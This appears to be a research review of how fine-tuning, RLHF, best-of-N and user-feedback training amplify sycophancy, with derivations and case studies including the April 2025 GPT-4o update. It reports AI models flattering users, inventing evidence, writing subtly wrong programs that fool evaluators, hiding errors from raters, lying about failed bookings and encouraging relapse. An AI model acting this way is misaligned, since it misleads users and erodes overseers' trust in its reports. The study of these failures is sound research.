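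These base models had a clear tilt on opinions, unlike the OpenAI models that nostalgebraist tested. The methods differ, though, because Yang and colleagues had models write their answers and discarded any without a clear position. In the advice test, human replies validated the user 19.3% of the time, not far below the rate for all base-model replies. Validation is not always flattery, since a distressed person may need reassurance, but the increase after supervised fine-tuning is too large to dismiss.

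RLHF usually starts from a fine-tuned model, which already validates users in most of its advice, however often the base model did. Even when RL starts directly from a base model, a validation rate of 22% would mean that most groups of eight replies contain at least one that validates the user. Shapira and colleagues' analysis of how preference training can amplify agreement therefore applies to a behavior that is already common before that training begins.

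Human feedback may still be the original source of flattery learned in supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues note that a sizable part of the example answers came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training. Some of the flattery in the examples may have come from approval that people gave to another model.

### Behaviors these tests do not measure

Forced-choice tests can also make a model's preference for one label look like flattery. Yang and colleagues asked models for a one-label verdict on 2,000 posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The OLMo 3 base model cleared the writer in 99.7% of cases and the SmolLM3 base model in 0.2%. Each model gave almost always the same label, whatever the post described, so neither figure measures a tendency to flatter.

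A single-letter answer also tells us little about behavior that takes many sentences. A model may choose the user's side half the time but almost never write a page of tailored praise, invent a study to support the user's belief, or exploit a particular person's insecurities. The advice test comes closer, but it measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's assumptions, and a reply can do all of these without fabricating anything. The second premise is therefore well supported for simple agreement and ordinary validation, but these tests don't show whether it holds for elaborate deception.

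Measuring how often a base model invents evidence would take large samples of full replies. Even if none of 3,027 replies contained invented evidence, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, which is high enough for RL to reinforce the behavior.

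## How preference training turns occasional flattery into frequent flattery

Before preference training begins, models usually already agree with users and validate them on many prompts. Whether training makes this more common depends on which of their answers the reward favors. Shapira and colleagues derived the exact relationship for an idealized model that maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, then traced the reward back to raters' comparisons.

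The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. An answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it, and a policy's sycophancy is its average probability of agreeing. Errors a model would make without a hint from the user do not count as sycophancy.

### From reward to behavior

Let g equal 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of g is the policy's agreement rate. The optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(βr) and divides by Z, the average of exp(βr) under the starting policy. If E₀ denotes an average under the starting policy, the new agreement rate is

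E₀[g · exp(βr)] / Z

Subtracting the old rate, E₀[g], and putting everything over Z gives

(E₀[g · exp(βr)] − E₀[g] · E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z

The numerator is the definition of a covariance, so

change in rate = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward across the starting policy's answers. Because this covariance depends on the starting policy, the same reward model can increase flattery in one model and reduce it in another. The derivation also holds for any other behavior, such as writing in bullet points.

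With only two kinds of answer, the covariance takes a simpler form. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of agreeing and correcting answers before training, and m₁ and m₀ the averages of exp(βr) within each group. Then

change in rate = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose a model flatters the user 5% of the time and corrects them the other 95%. Flattery earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0, and β is 3. Then m₁ is e³, or about 20.1, m₀ is 1, and Z is 0.05 × 20.1 + 0.95, or about 1.95. The flattery rate increases by 0.05 × 0.95 × 19.1 / 1.95, or about 0.46, so it rises from 5% to about 51%. If the rate had started at 0.01%, it would have risen only to about 0.2%.

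Shapira and colleagues remark that amplification effectively disappears when the starting policy is confident in its own knowledge, because the product p₁ · p₀ is then close to zero. This is true of the change in percentage points, but the same formula can be rearranged as

new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Training multiplies the odds of flattery by 20.1 in both examples. The rarer behavior stays rare after training only because its initial odds were so low, and stronger training can make it common.

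| Flattery before training | Optimum with β = 3 | Optimum with β = 10 | Best of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 51% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 17% | 99.6% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 69% | 0.6% |

The two middle columns assume that training reaches the optimum. In practice, if RL draws 512 answers per step, a behavior that occurs in 0.01% of answers would appear about once every 20 steps. A long run would have hundreds of chances to reinforce it, and a very short one might have none.

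### Selecting the best of N samples

The last column describes best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. No training takes place, but the selection changes how often users see flattery.

Let U be the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 samples all score no higher, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the answer's probability by N · U^(N−1). The same subtraction as before gives

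change in rate = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

Apart from ties, this describes the procedure exactly, whereas RL in practice only approximates its optimum. The table assumes that the reward model prefers every flattering answer to every correction. If each sample is flattering with probability p, the selected answer is flattering whenever at least one of the N samples is, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

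Because U cannot exceed 1, best-of-N cannot make an answer more than N times as likely. With 64 samples, a behavior that starts in 0.01% of answers cannot exceed 0.64%, even if the reward model always scores it highest. Reaching 50% would take about 6,900 samples. RL has no such ceiling, because the policy changes during training.

### Average rewards and extreme rewards

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the agreement rate changes by approximately β times the covariance of agreement with the reward itself. The direction of the change then depends only on the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers to the same prompt. If the tilt is positive, weak optimization increases flattery.

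Stronger optimization can reverse the effect and make agreement less frequent, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct an example of this kind. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5% earn 3, so the tilt is +0.85. From a starting rate of 50%, agreement rises to 58% at β = 1 but falls to 26% at β = 2, because the optimum shifts toward the few corrections that earn 3.

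Real training might take longer to make that shift, or never make it. Excellent corrections are 2.5% of all answers in this example, so about 82% of groups of eight would contain none. In those groups, the flattering answers would score highest.

### From raters' comparisons to reward tilt

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

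The difference between two rewards is therefore the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer. The reward gap of 1 in the worked example means that raters choose flattery over correction about 73% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, if this model fits raters' preferences and there is enough data, the reward tilt equals the average of these log-odds over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. Comparisons between two flattering answers do not affect the tilt. Raters could prefer agreement both with users who support a policy and with users who oppose it, so balancing a dataset politically would not remove the tilt.

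The tilt can be negative even when raters prefer flattery in most pairs. Suppose 90% of flattering answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so clumsy that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer flattery in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the clumsy answers lose so heavily. This negative tilt should not reassure a developer, because training at β = 1 would still raise the share of flattering answers from 50% to 57%. It would almost eliminate the clumsy flattery and make the rest more common.

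Reward models also fit preferences imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues bound the effect of this error. If all win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by an average of three percentage points on mixed pairs, a rater bias above 0.33 guarantees that the reward model tilts toward flattery. A bias of 0.33 corresponds to raters choosing flattery about 58% of the time. With a smaller bias, the reward model might or might not tilt toward flattery.

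Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes feedback more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but it matters for chat services that learn from their own users' ratings.

### How often reward models favor agreement

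To see how common positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user's stance and another 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

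The reward models favored correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% they gave the agreeing answers a higher average score, which would have pushed a policy toward the user's mistake. They favored agreement slightly more after challenges than after suggestions, and the larger reward models were no better than the smallest.

The team then tested whether tilt predicts behavior. They sampled answers from a separate fine-tuned Llama 3 model, this time without telling it to agree with or correct the user, and used best-of-N to choose among them. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with positive tilt and fell on prompts with negative tilt. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the answers, but the tilt carried over to answers from another model. The Llama model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

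The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of these effects. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to agree may have produced a more confident or encouraging style, which reward models could prefer regardless of content. The theorem depends on the answers a policy would give by itself, and the instructed answers may differ from those. One of the listed prompt templates also has the user suggest the correct answer, so agreement there is not a mistake. The challenge prompts did not use that template, so it cannot explain the positive tilt found with them.

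### What human raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters themselves reward agreement. The study analyzed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labeled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

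Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of at most 0.24.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined a larger sample and asked whether the agreement was appropriate. They used a language model to rate how strongly each answer validated the user, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The model's ratings matched human labels on about 92% of test items.

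| Dataset | Preferred answer validates more | Equal | Preferred answer validates less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for validation was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters preferred the more validating answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but preferred the less validating answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, so its large margin fits Shapira's conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

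Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. They also point out that in a dataset full of valid claims, rewarding agreement is reasonable but can still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

A weak preference can have a large effect if optimization is strong. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more validating answer in 59% of pairs, excluding ties, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. By the formula for the optimum, a validation rate of 5% would rise to about 13% at β = 3 and about 65% at β = 10. This conversion is rough because it ignores all other differences between the answers.

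### Convincing flattery against plain correction

Ordinary preference data may contain few polished arguments for false beliefs, so Sharma and colleagues also built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. They had a model write 4,096 answers agreeing with each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to compare these answers with two kinds of correction.

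The reward model scored the flattering answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. Much of this may reflect higher scores for detailed answers, because the brief corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, the flattering answer usually scored lower, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Human crowdworkers also usually preferred the corrections that came with explanations, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were judging another person's belief and could not look anything up. The test therefore measures how well raters can tell a persuasive falsehood from a correction, and gives little evidence of how they would respond to flattery of their own views.

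In a further test, the team instructed a model to flatter, sampled 4,096 of its answers to each misconception, and used different reward models to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Even the ideal judge chose some sycophantic answers, presumably because none of the 4,096 samples in those cases contained a correction. The exploration barrier can therefore also keep training from removing flattery, if a policy has almost stopped producing honest answers.

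### Mixed effects of optimization

When Sharma and colleagues optimized ordinary answers against the Claude 2 reward model, the effect on sycophancy depended on its type and on the optimization method. They measured whether the model adjusted its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, changed factual answers to match the user's suggestion, or repeated the user's misattribution of a poem. Best-of-N with up to 32 samples reduced changed answers and repeated misattributions. During Claude 2's RL training, however, adjusted feedback and repeated misattributions increased.

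The tendency to repeat the user's mistake fell under best-of-N and rose under RL, although both used the same reward model. This is consistent with the covariance theorem because the two procedures started from different policies and RL used its own mix of prompts. Sharma and colleagues also modified the reward model's input by adding a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation. Best-of-N then chose less sycophantic answers than it did with the unmodified reward model. So even where the usual reward reduced sycophancy, a better one could have reduced it further.

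Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its RL, and in open models most sycophancy also comes from earlier stages. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three models before and after preference training. Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase, 7.2 points, was in how often Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions. Yao and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo-2 more likely to abandon an answer when the user objected, but Tülu 3 less likely.

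These results are a serious objection to the claim that preference training is the main source of flattery. They are less of a problem for the claim that preference training amplifies flattery when the reward favors it, since the theorem also implies that flattery will decrease when the reward favors correction. The open models were also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar method, which adjusts the policy on a fixed set of compared answers rather than repeatedly sampling new answers and rewarding the best ones. They may therefore learn to exploit a reward's weaknesses less than they would under RL.

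One of Yang's findings does not fit the theory easily. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by only 2.2 points during preference training but by 11.7 points in the next stage, which used verifiable rewards. It is not obvious why rewarding correct mathematics or code would increase political agreement. The increase may be a side effect of updates to shared parameters, or the algorithm may have strengthened tendencies that were already common, as clipping did under random rewards. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

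Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a more controlled test of RL. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an automated judge to favor agreement. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a grading rubric that emphasized or suppressed the value. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasized these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and decreased it in others. RL can thus turn a judge's preference for agreement into model behavior, but the effect was modest even for values selected to produce it.

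### Penalizing agreement in the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ · A

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it does not. The penalty that returns the agreement rate to its starting value is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if the reward already favors correction. In the worked example, log(m₁ / m₀) is 3 and β is 3, so λ is 1, exactly the reward advantage that flattery had. Among all policies that do not increase agreement, the result is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. RL can still favor clearer corrections over confusing ones, because the penalty doesn't change their relative rewards.

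The correction prevents flattery from increasing but does not remove existing flattery. A model that validated a false belief 80% of the time before RL could still do so just as often afterwards. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues describe a version with one shared λ. This holds the average agreement rate constant, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

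Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), which reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal under best-of-N. No one has shown that the calculated penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

A developer would also need a program that recognizes both the user's false belief and the model's agreement with it, and errors in that program could undo the correction. Suppose the earlier model flatters 5% of the time, and the program misses one flattering answer in ten because the agreement is subtle. With a penalty of 1 and β = 3, undetected flattery rises from 0.5% of all answers to about 9%. With β = 10, it rises to 99%, so strong optimization would replace open flattery with flattery that the program cannot detect.

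### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a widely shared example in which the model called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius".

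The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its early assessment, several changes contributed to the sycophancy, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

Reward tilt could explain how this happens. Suppose the primary signal favors corrections by 0.5 and user ratings favor agreement by 1. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined tilt toward agreement is −0.2, so training reduces flattery. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is +0.1, so training increases flattery, even though neither signal has changed and the primary one still has the larger weight. OpenAI did not publish its weights or tilts, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Thumbs ratings also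 come from the people who wrote the prompts, which is the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be most prone to sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well on both.

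Memory may have contributed to the sycophancy without any change in the reward. OpenAI saw memory worsen it in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

The episode is good evidence that optimizing for users' approval can contribute to flattery in a widely used product, but it provides little evidence about sampling rates because OpenAI did not report how often the model flattered people before the update, after it, or at the start of RL. Training might have raised ordinary flattery from 20% of relevant answers to 60%, a sixfold increase in the odds, or extravagant praise from 0.01% to 10%, a roughly 1,100-fold increase in the odds. Users would have seen a more flattering model in either case. To tell the two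 apart, OpenAI would have to sample the starting policy many times on the same prompts.

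## Training that made wrong answers more convincing to human raters

Besides preferring flattery, raters can mistake wrong answers for right ones, and training might make this mistake more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; not the team that proposed CoT-Pass@K) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using real people instead of simulated users. After RLHF, their models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted many more of their wrong answers.

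### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, based on the APPS dataset, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every unit test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

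Neither starting policy was a base model. For reading, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 example answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs. They then ran RL with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, using one of three rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for reading, fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments;
- a general reward model for reading, fitted to comparisons from Chatbot Arena;
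- for programming, a reward for passing the two easiest unit tests.

The programming reward imitated human evaluators by using only two tests per program. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.63) and more closely than the full set of tests did (0.49).

The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of an average passage at 250 words a minute. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written an answer.

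### Approval without accuracy

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed. The false-positive rate covers only questions that both the starting policy and the trained model got wrong.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
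| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If correctness had stayed the same, approved wrong answers would have grown by about 11, 8 and 14 points in the three runs, as a share of all answers. Approved right answers would have fallen by about 5 points in the first run and hardly changed in the other two. After task-specific training, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

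Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain their additional errors. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three runs, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. With only ten evaluators, the programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading result).

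Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to find out what had changed. In the reading task, both the starting policy and the trained model made up evidence, but the starting policy's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The starting policy also often contradicted itself, for example by defending one option and then switching to the other. The trained model argued more consistently, and its logical errors were harder to spot. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

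The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. These programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, only the trained model's passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed just 26.8% of the APPS tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%.

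### Training with a correct reward

The team also trained models with an oracle reward, given only for choosing the right answer in reading and for passing every unit test in programming. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, while human approval rose slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards.

This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the effect, because RL with a correct reward did not produce it. The programming comparison is the cleaner of the two because both rewards used unit tests on the same kind of program and differed only in how many tests counted. A program that passed the two tests in the two-test reward but failed 30 others would get the same reward as a correct program, while the oracle would give it no reward.

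In the reading task, the oracle reward removed the reward model's mistakes, but it also did not depend on the argument, so the model had no incentive to argue well. Evaluators often found the resulting explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. A reward that always identified the right choice but was also higher for good arguments might still have made the remaining wrong answers more persuasive.

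### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they dispute Wen's claim that the effect arose under standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues found that the code for the reading task cut each passage to about 480 tokens before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without the passage. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it. Training could still reward some arguments more than others, so it could improve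 little besides persuasiveness. The starting policy chose option B 88.5% of the time, and when Chandna and colleagues ran the original setup themselves, trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers.

The critics then retrained with the general reward model and gave the full passage to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before choosing, and rewrote the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in their copy of the original run.

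That last run weakens the critics' claim that missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because the new model or the new prompts were apparently enough to stop accuracy from falling. The critics also define reward hacking narrowly, as reward rising while accuracy falls. But a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what Wen's team reported.

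The critics did not repeat the human study, so no one knows how convincing the repaired model's wrong answers are. Even if evaluators still accepted 65% of them, the higher accuracy would reduce the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted from about 33% to 18%.

In a reply published with an earlier version of the critique, Wen's team says that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They say they withheld the passage to simulate real raters, who cannot check a long article in the time they have. They add that many companies also truncate text during RL, and that the team never prompted or trained the models to deceive. The critics respond that the paper does not mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier research Wen's team cites as a precedent had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A commenter on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead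 Humans via RLHF*, the critique's original posting, adds that later papers cited the experiment as a natural example of misalignment.

The critics are probably right that the reading experiment does not represent ordinary RLHF, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let the policy read the text. The experiment is still useful evidence about what training does when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts that determine the answer.

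The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect, though they did not retrain the programming model. If the oracle run had the same limits, its much smaller rise in false positives also suggests that truncation was not the main cause.

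### Why a careful rater can reward concealment

Raters can reward bad work even when they reason well about everything they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that installs software while a rater reads only the log. After installing a graphics driver, the assistant can stop, try to install a second package called CUDA, or try to install it with error messages switched off. If the attempt with messages off fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had stopped.

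In this example, stopping is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5. The rater dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure is worth −6. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped | No mention of CUDA | 0 | −3 |
| The installation failed openly | An error | −5 | −5 |
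| The installation failed and the assistant hid it | No mention of CUDA | −6 | −3 |

The rater's estimate for a silent log is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6), or −3. This average is sensible, but it gives a hidden failure two points more than an open one, even though the rater would consider the hidden failure worse if they knew about it. A successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages are switched off, so switching them off doesn't lower the assistant's score when the installation succeeds.

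If concealment carries an extra penalty of r, a hidden failure scores higher whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors, but would also give a lower score to an assistant that honestly stopped. Lang and colleagues show that such a rater can push the assistant into attempting a risky installation just to prove it is hiding nothing.

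In his post about the paper, Lang distinguishes this problem from a lack of time or expertise. More time would not help the rater in the example, because the log does not contain the missing fact. Wen's evaluators had the whole passage but too little time to read it. The reward models were closer to Lang's rater, because they never received the passage. Lang also connects the theory to false positives. If answers are simply right or wrong and raters are certain of their verdicts, the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy equals the policy's exposure, which is the share of its answers that are wrong but approved.

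The theory describes the best policy for a given rater, but not whether training will find it. In the example, the assistant has only a few possible actions, so it will soon try switching off the error messages. A language model might also do this occasionally from the start, since the command is common in shell scripts. It may produce an elaborate false argument much less often.

### What the starting policy already did

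The starting policies in Wen's experiments already produced many wrong answers that convinced human evaluators, so RL did not have to create this behavior. In the reading task, about half of the answers were wrong and evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of those, so more than a fifth of all answers were both wrong and convincing. The programming figure is similar, at about 19%, if the starting policy solved 35% of the problems, as Chandna and colleagues measured.

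The increases are also small enough for reweighting to explain. Training multiplied the odds of an evaluator accepting a wrong answer by 2.2 to 2.7. By the formula for the optimum, this only requires convincing wrong answers to receive about 1/β more reward than unconvincing ones. The programming reward depended on the starting policy's abilities, because the team defined the two easiest tests as those that most programs sampled from that policy passed.

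But an average false-positive rate can't show whether the starting policy could have misled people on the same questions as the trained model, because evaluators judged only one answer per model to each question. A 30% rate could mean that every problem had a 30% chance of getting a convincing wrong program, or that 30% of problems always got one and the rest never did. In the first case, training could have just favored convincing programs the model already wrote. In the second, training would have had to produce new ones for most problems.

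The descriptions of the answers leave the same uncertainty. The starting policy already invented evidence, which suggests that RL improved an existing behavior. But the combination of consistent argument, plausible statistics and a well-hidden fallacy may have been rare or absent before RL. If a technique appeared in none of 250 answers, its true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, it would have appeared about 22 times in a single pass through the 2,165 programming problems used for RL, often enough for RL to reinforce it.

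### A test that could decide the question

Researchers could settle this with a version of pass@k that counts misleading answers instead of correct ones. The programming task suits it best, because unit tests can identify wrong programs cheaply and the starting policy is public. The procedure would be:

1. Sample 1,024 programs per problem from the starting policy and from the trained model, on problems that neither saw in training. Use the prompts, token limits and temperature of the RL run.
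2. Keep the programs that fail the full set of tests but pass a few simple tests that evaluators wrote in advance.
3. Show a random selection of these to new evaluators, with the original ten-minute limit and no indication of which model wrote them. Count a program as misleading only if three evaluators independently accept it.
4. Use the share accepted to estimate the number of misleading programs among all the samples for that problem. Put this number in place of the number of correct answers in the pass@k formula, and average the result over problems for each k.

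Three evaluators are necessary because chance approvals add up over many attempts, as lucky guesses do in mathematics. If each evaluator independently accepts 5% of even clumsy programs by mistake, the chance that at least one of 64 such programs is accepted is 96% with one evaluator but 0.8% if all three must accept it. The researchers should also show evaluators some of the programs that failed the simple tests, in case people accept those too.

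An automatic detector could not yet replace the evaluators. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model's programs. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

Suppose the trained model regularly misleads evaluators on a problem. If the starting policy also does so at least once in 64 samples, RL could have sampled and reinforced that behavior early in training. If the starting policy never does so in 1,024 samples, it probably misleads evaluators less than 0.3% of the time, and the model may have learned during training to combine more common parts into the misleading program. Repeating the count on models saved during training would show whether those parts became common first.

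A smaller study could test reweighting more directly. The programming reward was all or nothing, so the formula for the optimum multiplies the probability of every program that passes the two easiest tests by the same factor, leaving the proportions among those programs unchanged. If reweighting explains the whole effect, the trained model's wrong programs that pass both tests should fool evaluators no more often than the starting policy's wrong programs that pass them on the same problem, and should be no harder to read. Wen's comparison of readability included wrong programs that failed the easy tests, so it doesn't test this prediction. If the trained model's programs were still more convincing in this narrower comparison, the pass@k-style test could show whether the starting policy produced such programs at all.

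## Manipulation learned by models that rarely manipulated at the start

In Wen's experiments, the starting policies already gave convincing wrong answers about a fifth of the time, so RL had many to reinforce. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that almost never manipulated anyone. They trained it on the approval of simulated users, and within a few rounds it was lying about failed bookings and encouraging users with addictions to relapse.

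### How iterated KTO works

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free, but users rarely compare two answers to the same prompt, as ordinary RLHF requires. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single answers labeled good or bad. Williams and colleagues repeated it in a loop:

1. The current model holds one conversation from each of a set of new starting situations, by default 160 per environment.
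2. A second language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the rating model gives each one.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Out of every 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. One pass of KTO training raises the probability of the model's replies in the first group, relative to a reference copy of the model, and lowers it in the second.
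5. The updated model begins the next round.

The team continued until the ratings stopped rising. All the examples came from the model's own samples, and it explored only through random sampling, so the exploration barrier applies here as it does to GRPO. In early experiments, fine-tuning only on the highest-rated conversations gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

The reward makes exploration easier than in mathematics, where GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the policy always fails. In iterated KTO, some conversations always rank in the top sixteenth, even if every reply is harmless, and the weighted average can distinguish a reply scored 6.3 from one scored 6.4.

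### Behavior before and after training

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected approval to diverge from the user's interests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the roughly 130,000 starting situations.

| Setting | Situation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit | Almost no harmful replies | Encouraged drug use, violence and theft, sometimes with practical advice |
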